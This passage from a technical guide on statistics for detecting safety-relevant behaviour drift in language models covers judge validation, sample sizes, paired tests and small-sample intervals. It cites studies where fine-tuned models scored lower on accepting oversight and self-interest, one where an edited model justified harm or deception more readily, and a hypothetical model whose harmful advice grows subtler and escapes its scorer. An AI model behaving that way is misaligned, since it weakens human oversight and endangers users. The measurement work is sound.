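The two columns are nearly proportional, so the finer scale added little here. Kaplan attributes this to a *ceiling effect*. With reasoning on, 97% of the reference copy's replies already scored 7, the maximum. Those scores can't rise, and a reply that becomes only slightly worse may still score 7.

Large falls in score are detectable even when the original model starts at the top of the scale. In Kaplan's quantization study, the original model had the top mark on all 40 arithmetic problems. When a crude shortcut skipped 13 of its 28 layers, the model got eight of them wrong and the average rating fell by 1.24 points. To detect smaller changes, Kaplan advises writing questions on which the original model scores away from both ends of the scale.

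The third kind of score is a distance between whole texts, which doesn't require the tester to decide what to look for. Rauba and colleagues measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. They asked GPT-4 a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. Playing a comedian shifted the answers significantly, while playing a doctor did not.

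The result can depend on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models, the instruction to act as a doctor had a significant effect under three of them but not the fourth. A distance also does not show what kind of behaviour changed, or whether the answers became safer or more dangerous, so a large distance is a good reason to read them. A small change of text can matter more than a large one. Kaplan reports that replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a punctuation mark.

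### Validating an automatic scorer

The basic check on the scorer is to have people label a sample of replies without seeing the scorer's labels or knowing which version wrote each reply. Kaplan labelled 20 replies this way, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more. Where a reply took a clear position, the scorer agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time. This is limited evidence of agreement with people, because a person labelled only 20 replies. On a separate set of harmful requests, the scorer agreed with the reviewers on 71 of 72 replies, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

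Another way to check a scorer is to run it on answers of known quality. Kaplan ran the medical-advice scorer on published answers to 200 questions. It labelled every correct answer safe but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones.

Scoring the same replies twice measures the scorer's consistency. Kaplan's 98.5% agreement on 600 replies means that the scorer added little random noise, but it doesn't show that the scores were correct, because a scorer can make the same mistake twice. Consistency can also differ between versions of a judge, so each version needs its own check. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.16% of its verdicts when it judged the same material again, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 14.71%.

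Using a second judge shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge. In Kaplan's quantization study, Claude Opus 5 ranked the replies much as the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, did, but rated them 0.36 points lower on average. The tolerance band was ±0.3 points, so a tester who changed judges halfway through would have measured unacceptable drift in an unchanged model.

Two scorers can give results in opposite directions for the same change. Kaplan's yes-or-no scorer produced the 19-point fall in Llama's refusals after training on correct advice, while the graded judge's average rating rose by 0.46. With so few requests, noise may explain part of the difference. The locked baseline should specify which score decides the outcome.

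### When scoring errors cancel

A scorer does not have to be accurate to detect drift if it makes the same errors before and after the change. If a judge rates every reply 0.36 points too low, both averages are 0.36 too low, but the difference between them is correct.

Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel only partly. Suppose a scorer mistakes a fraction α of compliant replies for refusals and misses a fraction β of the real refusals. If the true refusal rate is *p*, the measured rate is:

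(1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*) = α + (1 − α − β)*p*

Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the α at the start but leaves the multiplier (1 − α − β). With α = 5% and β = 10%, a true fall from 90% to 80% would appear as a fall from 81.5% to 73%, or 8.5 points instead of 10. These constant errors can't create apparent drift in an unchanged system, but they make real drift look 15% smaller. A true fall of 5.5 points would appear as about 4.7 points, which is inside a 5-point tolerance band.

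The scorer that caught 77% of harmful medical answers also undercounts them. It labelled as harmful 54% of the answers from the copy that had only harmful training and ran with reasoning off. The true figure is probably about 70% (54 ÷ 0.77), if that copy's harmful answers were as easy to recognise as the published harmful answers.

The multiplier can also differ between the systems being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well Mistral Large could judge answers to biology questions. The multiplier was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

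A change in the prompt can also make an automatic scorer overstate a change in behaviour. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. A follow-up message either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or expressed confidence in its knowledge. According to the automatic scorer, the confident message raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A separate AI rater's labels for the same replies showed a rise of only 2.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Relative to the rater, the scorer overstated the effect by 7 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8), even though the two agreed on 92% of replies in a balanced sample. Crayton had no human labels, so the rater may have been wrong in some cases too.

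Kaplan cites the null tests as evidence that a scorer's errors cancel. This is reasonable for a constant bias, but a null test compares two samples from an unchanged system, which contain the same kinds of reply, so it would not reveal an error that affects only a new kind of reply. The validation sample should therefore include replies from both versions of the system, with separate error rates for each.

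In the worst case, the perturbation changes the model's behaviour in a way that the scorer is bad at detecting. Suppose further training made a model's harmful medical advice subtler, so that the scorer caught 50% of it instead of 77%. If the model still gave harmful advice 70% of the time, the measured rate would fall from 54% to 35%, and the model would appear to have improved.

A change in the judge can make scores drift even when the replies stay the same. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge rescored stored answers on a later day. The measured rate of bias fell from 12.5% to 8.5% in one set and from 19.7% to 16.1% in another, but rose from 18.9% to 20.4% in a third. The likely cause was a command-line tool that had updated itself and started adding about 520 tokens before the scoring instructions. The remedy was to turn off automatic updates and rescore answers from both sides of the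 update in a single day.

Scoring the stored baseline answers and the new answers together, in shuffled order, prevents most problems of this kind. If the old judge is no longer available, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first trying the new one on a fixed set of replies that the old judge scored. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the tester can adjust for the difference. If the replies rank in a different order, the tester has to rescore the old answers. If the new judge cannot distinguish good replies from bad ones, it is unsuitable.

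### Scoring different behaviours separately

An overall score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest scores fell by 18 points and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. The combined score fell by only 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4.

If seven scores have equal weight, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by less than 3 points, and a rise in another can offset that. Testers should therefore report each behaviour separately, with its own tolerance band, even if they also calculate an overall index. The statistical analysis then has to account for the higher chance of a false alarm when several behaviours are tested.

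### Finding changes nobody thought to score

Separate scores still cover only the behaviours that someone chose to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a way to look for others:

1. The original and modified models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. The testers set aside some prompts in each group. A language model reads 20 pairs of answers to the remaining prompts and writes a short description of how the two models differ.
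3. A second language model receives this description and one answer to a set-aside prompt, with no indication of which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
4. The description passes if these ratings separate the two models' answers better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The set-aside prompts are essential because a language model asked to describe how two sets of texts differ will nearly always find differences. As a positive control, Pope and colleagues used hidden instructions to give a model 36 different personality traits, one at a time. The method identified each trait in all four of its runs, using prompts written to test other traits.

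The method was then applied to a Llama 3 8B model with ten edited facts. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers found almost no change. But on prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 out of 135 descriptions passed. The edited model tended to bring up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also justified harm or deception more readily.

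The findings depend on the prompts. For a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions passed on the personality prompts. On sentence-completion prompts, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and the altered model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. This effect was weak, since ratings of one answer from each model would have put the two in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

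A description can pass the test and still get some details wrong, because the test checks only whether the whole description helps to tell the models apart. The method can also miss rare failures, and the answers in these case studies were at most 112 tokens long. At about nine US cents per description, the method is a cheap way to decide what to measure next. A tester who finds a worrying difference can write new questions about it and add a score for it to the next locked baseline.

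## How many prompts and how many repeats

A tester who plans to collect 1,000 answers could put 1,000 prompts to the system once each, or 100 prompts ten times each. Using more prompts usually gives a more precise score. Repeats reduce only the noise from variation between answers to the same prompt, while new prompts also reduce the noise from which prompts were chosen.

### Question noise and run-to-run noise

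Miller (2024) sets out the calculation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose the system refuses prompt *i* with probability *x*ᵢ. Some prompts get a refusal almost every time and others only half the time. The variance of *x*ᵢ across prompts, σ_q², is the question noise. The system may also refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. The variance of a single response to prompt *i* is *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ), and the average of this variance over all prompts, σ_r², is the run-to-run noise.

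Averaging *K* answers to a prompt divides its run-to-run variance by *K* but leaves *x*ᵢ as it was. Averaging over *n* independently chosen prompts then divides everything by *n*:

Variance of the mean score = σ_q²/*n* + σ_r²/(*nK*)

The number of repeats, *K*, appears only in the second term. As *K* grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches σ_q²/*n*, which only more prompts can reduce.

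In Miller's example, the probabilities *x*ᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance 1/6, so a single answer has a variance of 1/4. With *K* answers per prompt, the variance falls to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of its single-answer value. Two answers per prompt remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds. The table applies this to a test that starts with 100 prompts.

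| Total answers | Standard error if the tester repeats the 100 prompts | Standard error if the tester adds new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

By the same formula, if the total number of answers is fixed at *T* = *nK*, the variance is (*K*σ_q² + σ_r²)/*T*, which is smallest when *K* is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a different kind of model comparison, assuming that new prompts take no resources to obtain.

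Repeats can help even less with real models than in Miller's example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under each of two prompt templates. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. About 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs, so there was little run-to-run noise to average away. The temperature was fairly low, at 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at a higher one.

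Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run noise. In a true-or-false version of the example, a model that answered a question correctly 60% of the time would now always get it right, and one that answered it correctly 40% of the time would always get it wrong. The variance of a single answer stays at 1/4, but all of it is now question noise, which repeats can't reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test. If the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, it is better to use the probability of the correct answer as the score. This removes the run-to-run noise completely, but it doesn't work for models that reason before answering.

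The formula applies when the tester wants to know about similar prompts in general. If the claim concerns only the prompts in the test, question noise is irrelevant and the variance is σ_r²/(*nK*). With 100 prompts and ten repeats in Miller's example, the standard error is 1.3 points for those exact prompts and 3.2 points for prompts of that kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls these two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models can differ significantly on one and not on the other. Safety testers nearly always care about the wider population of prompts, since users will send prompts that aren't in the test.

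### Pairing the answers prompt by prompt

A before-and-after test measures a difference between two scores, and much of the question noise disappears from that difference if both versions answer the same prompts. A prompt that is hard to refuse lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Let ω² be the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the true change in *x*ᵢ. The variance of the measured drift is then:

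[ω² + (σ²_before + σ²_after)/*K*]/*n*

If the system has not changed, or if every prompt's refusal probability has moved by the same amount, ω² is zero.

The earlier example of 200 harmful requests shows how much pairing can help. Refusals fell from 180 to 170, and treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gave a standard error of 3.3 points. Suppose the tester now compares the answers prompt by prompt and finds 18 flips, 14 from refusal to compliance and 4 the other way. For yes-or-no scores with one answer per prompt, the variance of the drift is the share of prompts that flipped minus the square of the drift, divided by *n*:

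(0.09 − 0.05²)/200 = 0.00044

The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.1 to −0.9 points. The same 5-point fall that was inconclusive before is now evidence of a change.

Pairing helps more when fewer prompts flip. With 30 flips (20 in one direction and 10 in the other), the standard error would be 2.7 points and the interval would just include zero. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 44 prompts would flip and pairing would not help.

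Wang (2025) measured these quantities on real models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. One example uses models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" here means taking enough answers per problem to remove most of the run-to-run noise.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
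| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column shows how large a *measured* difference has to be to count as detected. The true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is roughly 15 points with the weakest method and 3 to 6 with the strongest.

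Wang found that repeats were well worth having. This seems to contradict the results on the 99 programming problems, but Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured one model's score, where question noise dominates. Pairing removes most of that noise from a comparison, and what remains is largely run-to-run noise, which repeats can reduce. Wang found this pattern on most of the tests examined. In one comparison between two models in training that had started from the same saved version, the standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from run-to-run noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer.

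A model before and after an update is a similarly close pair, so repeats should help in stability tests too. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, but Kaplan found much the same for behaviour. In six paired comparisons of self-interest scores, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability. Real differences in drift between questions accounted for at most 25%, and the scorer for 2% to 16%. A perfectly consistent scorer would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most about 8%.

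When nothing has changed, ω² is zero and only the total number of answers matters, so 50 prompts asked four times each give the same precision as 200 asked once. The smaller set is still a worse test, because real drift may affect only some prompts. Suppose an update makes the system comply with one kind of request that accounts for 5% of the population. A random set of 20 prompts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing that kind entirely, even if each prompt is asked ten times. With 200 different prompts, the chance is about 1 in 30,000.

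### Paraphrases and other related prompts

The formulas so far assume that the tester chose each prompt independently. Many test sets instead contain groups of related prompts, such as several wordings of one question, and the answers within a group tend to be alike. If each group has *m* prompts and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent prompts by a factor known as the *design effect*:

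1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Six paraphrases of the same question with a correlation of 0.4 have a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. A test with 30 questions, each worded six ways, produces 180 replies, but they carry only as much information as 60 independent ones. A tester who overlooks this will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

The standard error can be larger still when questions are related. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On a mathematics test that gives each problem in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9.

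Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated. In the programming study, the correlation between two runs of the same problem was 0.74 for the median model. With five runs per problem, the design effect was therefore about 4, so the 495 answers gave about as much information about performance on new problems as 124 independent answers would. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable once they calculated the intervals correctly.

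Pairing helps here as well, because the difficulty that a group shares cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Kaplan's design effects for six paraphrases ranged from 0.9 in a comparison with almost no drift to 3.0 in the comparison with the most. This is expected because an unchanged system differs from itself only by chance, and chance differences in one wording are unrelated to those in another. When the system has drifted, some questions drift more than others, and they do so across all their wordings.

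The tester can calculate a correct standard error by averaging the drift within each group and treating the group averages as the data, or by resampling whole groups, as Kaplan did. Paraphrases are still worth including if the system's sensitivity to wording matters, but 180 unrelated questions would usually give a more precise result than 30 questions in six wordings.

### The smallest drift a test can detect

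Once the tester has an estimate of the standard error, a simple rule gives the minimum detectable drift:

Minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Measured drift has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true drift were exactly that large, chance would push the measured value below the limit half the time, so the test would have only 50% power. If the true drift were 0.84 standard errors larger, the power would be 80%. The multiplier is 3.2 for 90% power and 3.6 for 95%. These larger multipliers are better for a tester who considers a missed safety failure worse than a false alarm.

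The minimum detectable drift describes the design and should not serve as a threshold for the result. If it is 10 points, a measured drift of 8 points is still significant, because the significance threshold in that design is 7 points.

Turning the rule around gives the number of replies needed. For a rate that changes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with independent replies in both samples, the number needed *in each sample* is:

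*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Change in rate | Replies needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 |
| 90% to 85% | 683 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | about 4,050 |

Detecting a drift half as large takes roughly four times as many replies. The number needed also depends on the starting rate, because scores near 0% or 100% vary less than scores near 50%.

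The last row is an example that Kaplan uses to show how little a bare percentage can mean. If a report states that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, the rate has more than doubled, which sounds alarming. But a test with 500 answers per version would expect only two misaligned answers before and four or five after, and counts that small could easily come from an unchanged model. (With so few failures the formula itself becomes unreliable, and the tester needs exact methods.)

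Pairing lowers the numbers in the table. Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per prompt, the variance of a paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, the same as for a single score. This is half the unpaired variance, so about 340 prompts would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. The rule comes from comparisons of correctness, so a tester should check it against their own data. Related prompts raise the numbers. With a design effect of 3, the unpaired test would need about 2,050 replies, or 342 questions in six wordings each.

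Miller gives a version of the formula that includes pairing and repeats:

*n* = 2.8² × [ω² + (σ²_before + σ²_after)/*K*]/(drift)²

One of Miller's examples compares two models on a test of 198 questions, with an ω² of 1/9 and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. Asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6, while asking ten times as many questions once each would lower it to 4.2.

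Kaplan's drift study used a modest test. The table gives the minimum drift it could detect, in percentage points, for three of the comparisons. The first two columns of figures are each based on 30 questions, and the third is based on 35 requests.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
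| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

In the comparisons where Kaplan reports it, the minimum detectable drift was about 3 to 11 points on the two 30-question sets and 11 to 23 points on the harmful requests. Small changes are easier to detect when answers rarely vary. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions. Llama gave it to about 63%, so its result on the same questions was much less precise.

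The 35 harmful requests, the most familiar kind of safety test, gave the least precise results. A tester who ran only those requests could miss a 10-point fall in refusals more than half the time. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point drift on the noisier self-interest comparisons would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. By the same calculation, detecting that drift on harmful requests would take about 170 to 760 requests instead of 35.

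Kaplan calculated these figures after the experiments, from the observed standard errors. This is a sound way to report the precision of a finished test, but a tester deciding whether a test is worth running needs an estimate beforehand.

### Where the figure of 100 trials comes from

Round numbers for sample sizes circulate without the assumptions behind them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, presents a framework for checking whether an AI agent has become worse after a change. The introduction states that detecting a 10-point fall with 90% power takes about 100 trials per scenario, where a trial is one run of the agent on one task. It doesn't give the agent's original success rate, which the answer depends on. Bhardwaj's formula is:

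*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/0.10²

This formula gives 100 trials only if the agent originally succeeds about 95% of the time. It gives 190 at a success rate of 90% and 526 at 50%. Bhardwaj later says the figure of about 100 is based on the worst-case variance, but variance is highest at a 50% success rate. A worked example in the same report gives 109 trials for a 90% success rate, where the formula gives 190.

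Even with an original success rate of 95%, 100 trials of each version are too few to compare the two. The formula uses the original rate for both versions, but an agent's results vary more from run to run if its success rate has fallen to 85%. Using both rates gives 184 trials of each version, or 150 if the tester looks only for a fall.

Bhardwaj's figure is for testing each scenario separately, so a suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents. A team that only wants to know whether the *average* success rate has fallen by 10 points needs far fewer. If every scenario falls from 90% to 80%, five runs of each scenario before the perturbation and five after give 250 runs per version, close to the 263 needed for 90% power. But a failure confined to one scenario would be hard to detect this way, because even if the agent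 stopped succeeding at one of the 50 altogether, the average would fall by only 1.8 points.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best split between prompts and repeats depends on how much scores vary between prompts and how much they vary between repeats of the same prompt. The balance can differ even between two scores for the same replies. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. The choice of prompt accounted for about 3.5 times as much variance in the originality of the ideas as repeats did, but repeats accounted for eight times as much variance in the number of ideas as prompts did. A tester therefore needs to run a small pilot and analyse it separately for each behaviour score.

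The tester can't estimate ω² from a pilot that only collects repeated answers from the original system, because a system compared with itself has no drift to vary between prompts. The tester can estimate it from an earlier update or a positive control. Using the perturbed system would mean seeing some of the results before fixing the design.

The following procedure uses invented numbers for a test of refusals.

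1. **Run the pilot.** The tester puts 40 prompts to the original system and to a positive control, three times each. Two or three repeats are enough, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues found when they estimated the noise from part of their data and checked it against the rest.

2. **Estimate the run-to-run noise.** For a prompt with *K* answers and an observed refusal rate *p*, the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). Suppose this averages 0.05 for each version.

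3. **Estimate ω².** The tester averages the three answers to each prompt, subtracts one version's average from the other's, and finds that these differences have a variance of 0.053. Part of this is leftover run-to-run noise, (0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.033, so ω² is about 0.02. Skipping the subtraction would more than double the estimate. Wang reports that without this correction, estimates from five answers per question were off by 70% even with 2,000 questions.

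4. **Choose the number of repeats.** If the tester already has plenty of suitable prompts, each should get one answer per version, and repeats should wait until the prompts run out. If each new prompt costs money to write and check, some repetition pays. Adapting the cost formula of Zhou, Wen and colleagues to a paired test gives the best number of repeats:

   *K* = √[(σ²_before + σ²_after)/ω² × cost of a prompt/cost of a repeat]

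   With prompts at $1 and one more scored answer from both versions at 10 cents, this is √(5 × 10), or about 7.

5. **Calculate the minimum detectable drift.** If it is larger than the smallest drift that would matter, the tester needs a bigger budget or a less ambitious claim.

The table shows what a budget of $340 would buy.

| Repeats per prompt | Prompts | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
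| 1 | 309 | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 261 | 4.0 points |
| 7 | 200 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 113 | 4.2 points |

Anything from three to twenty repeats gives nearly the same precision, so it matters little that an estimate of ω² from 40 prompts could easily be wrong by half. Three repeats would be a sensible choice here because they provide most of the gain and leave money for 61 more prompts than the nominal optimum does. The extra prompts make the test more likely to include the requests that the update affected.

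The evidence for using all the available prompts first comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls among 200 multiple-choice questions. One plan, based on a 30-question pilot, used all the remaining questions first and then added new wordings of the instructions. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as that plan. However, Messing was estimating single scores, where repeats help least.

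On a safety benchmark, Messing found that repeats hardly mattered and most of the variance came from the choice of AI judge. Adding two judges and two wordings roughly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A before-and-after test with a single fixed judge avoids part of this problem, because a constant difference in strictness cancels when the two results are compared.

Giving every prompt the same number of repeats is the safer default, even if some repeats go to prompts that always get the same answer. *Position* (2025) proposes using the pilot to give more repeats to prompts whose scores vary more. But *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites statistical work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise in a small pilot can make such a plan less efficient than an equal split. For example, with yes-or-no scores, a prompt that the system refuses 90% of the time has a 73%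 chance of producing three refusals in a row. After those three refusals, the prompt would look perfectly stable and get no more repeats under the plan, so an occasional safety failure on it would go unnoticed.

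## What small samples can and cannot show

Suppose a tester collects ten replies before an update and ten after it. All ten earlier replies are acceptable, but only six of the later ones are. The fall from 100% to 60% is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, even though it looks large.

### Ten replies before and ten after

The standard method for small counts is Fisher's exact test, which works by counting arrangements. The 20 replies include four unacceptable ones. If the update made no difference, those four were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20. There are 4,845 ways to choose four replies from 20, and 210 of them put all four after the update:

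210/4,845 = 0.043

An equally lopsided result in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087. If only five of the later replies are acceptable, the calculation is 252/15,504 = 0.016, which doubles to 0.033. That difference of one reply makes the fall significant, though it hardly changes the evidence.

The table shows how far the later score has to fall when every baseline reply was acceptable.

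| Replies each time | Highest later score that is significantly worse | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none (0 of 3 gives 0.10) | – |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 44 of 50 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 94 of 100 | 0.029 |

With five replies before the perturbation and five after, a system can go from five acceptable replies to two without a significant result. A report of "no significant change" from so few replies therefore means very little. Even with ten replies each time, if the old system never fails and the new one gives acceptable replies 80% of the time, the test has only a 3% chance of detecting the fall. The chance is 37% if the new rate is 60%, and it exceeds 80% only when the new rate drops to about 40%.

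Fisher's test is also stricter than its 5% threshold suggests, because twenty replies can produce only a few different p-values, and there may be none just below 0.05. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* illustrates this with 10,000 simulated comparisons of two groups of ten. If an unchanged system shows the behaviour in 50% of replies, the actual false-alarm rate is 1.3%, and if it does so in 90%, the rate is about 0.1%. This strictness also makes the test miss more real changes.

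A tester who decided in advance to test only for a fall could use the one-sided value of 0.043 and report a change. Making that decision after seeing the replies would be cheating. When the samples differ in size, the two-sided value can depend on the convention used to calculate it. *Testing Spatial Symmetry Using Contingency Tables Based on Nearest Neighbor Relations* describes two conventions. The first adds up the probabilities of all arrangements no more likely than the observed one, and the second doubles the one-sided value. If 20 of 20 replies were acceptable before and 7 of 10 after, the first gives 0.030 and the second 0.059. The locked baseline should state which convention will be used.

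A large baseline helps here too. A later score of 8 acceptable replies out of 10 gives a p-value of 0.008 when compared with a baseline of 100 out of 100, but 0.47 when compared with a baseline of 10 out of 10.

### Error bars near 0% and 100%

The usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails for small samples with scores near 0% or 100%. If all ten replies are acceptable, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. If nine are acceptable, it runs from 71% to an impossible 109%.

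The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees only that averages of *large* samples are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to check smaller samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%.

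The 92.5% figure is an average over all possible success rates, and safety scores tend to be at the end of the scale where the interval misses the true rate most often. If the true rate is 99%, a test of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The interval then shrinks to the single value 100% and misses the true rate, so a "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. With ten replies and a true rate of 95%, it contains the true rate about 40% of the time.

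Bowyer and colleagues found that two easy alternatives performed well. The first is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that *true* rate. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

For ten acceptable replies out of ten, this is (1 + 0.192 ± 0.192)/1.384, which gives a range of 72% to 100%.

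The second method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the true rate before seeing any replies, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution (the posterior) is:

Beta(1 + acceptable replies, 1 + unacceptable replies)

With a uniform prior, ten successes in ten trials give a Beta(11, 1) posterior, under which the probability that the true rate is below *x* is *x*¹¹. Setting this probability to 2.5% and 97.5% gives a range of 71.5% to 99.8%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in this range. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

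| Acceptable replies | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |

Both methods assume independent replies. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

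### When no failures appear

A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *f*, the probability of *n* clean replies in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean replies | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
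| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of *n* replies fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than about 30. Ten clean replies are compatible with a system that fails one time in four, and ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 clean replies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to public safety tests. If a model passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. Kaur argues that such a result is strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. A clean run shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

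Kaur also calculates that at the 1% level a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure, while at 0.1% the single failure is stronger. A 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure, like a clean run, favours the lower rate.

These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test, so a run without failures on one kind of prompt doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate for another. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark against 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the queries.

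### Zero variation in the sample

A small test can look perfectly precise when all its scores are identical. If every reply scores 7 out of 7, or no prompt flips, the sample variance and standard error are both zero, but this shows only that no variation appeared in the sample.

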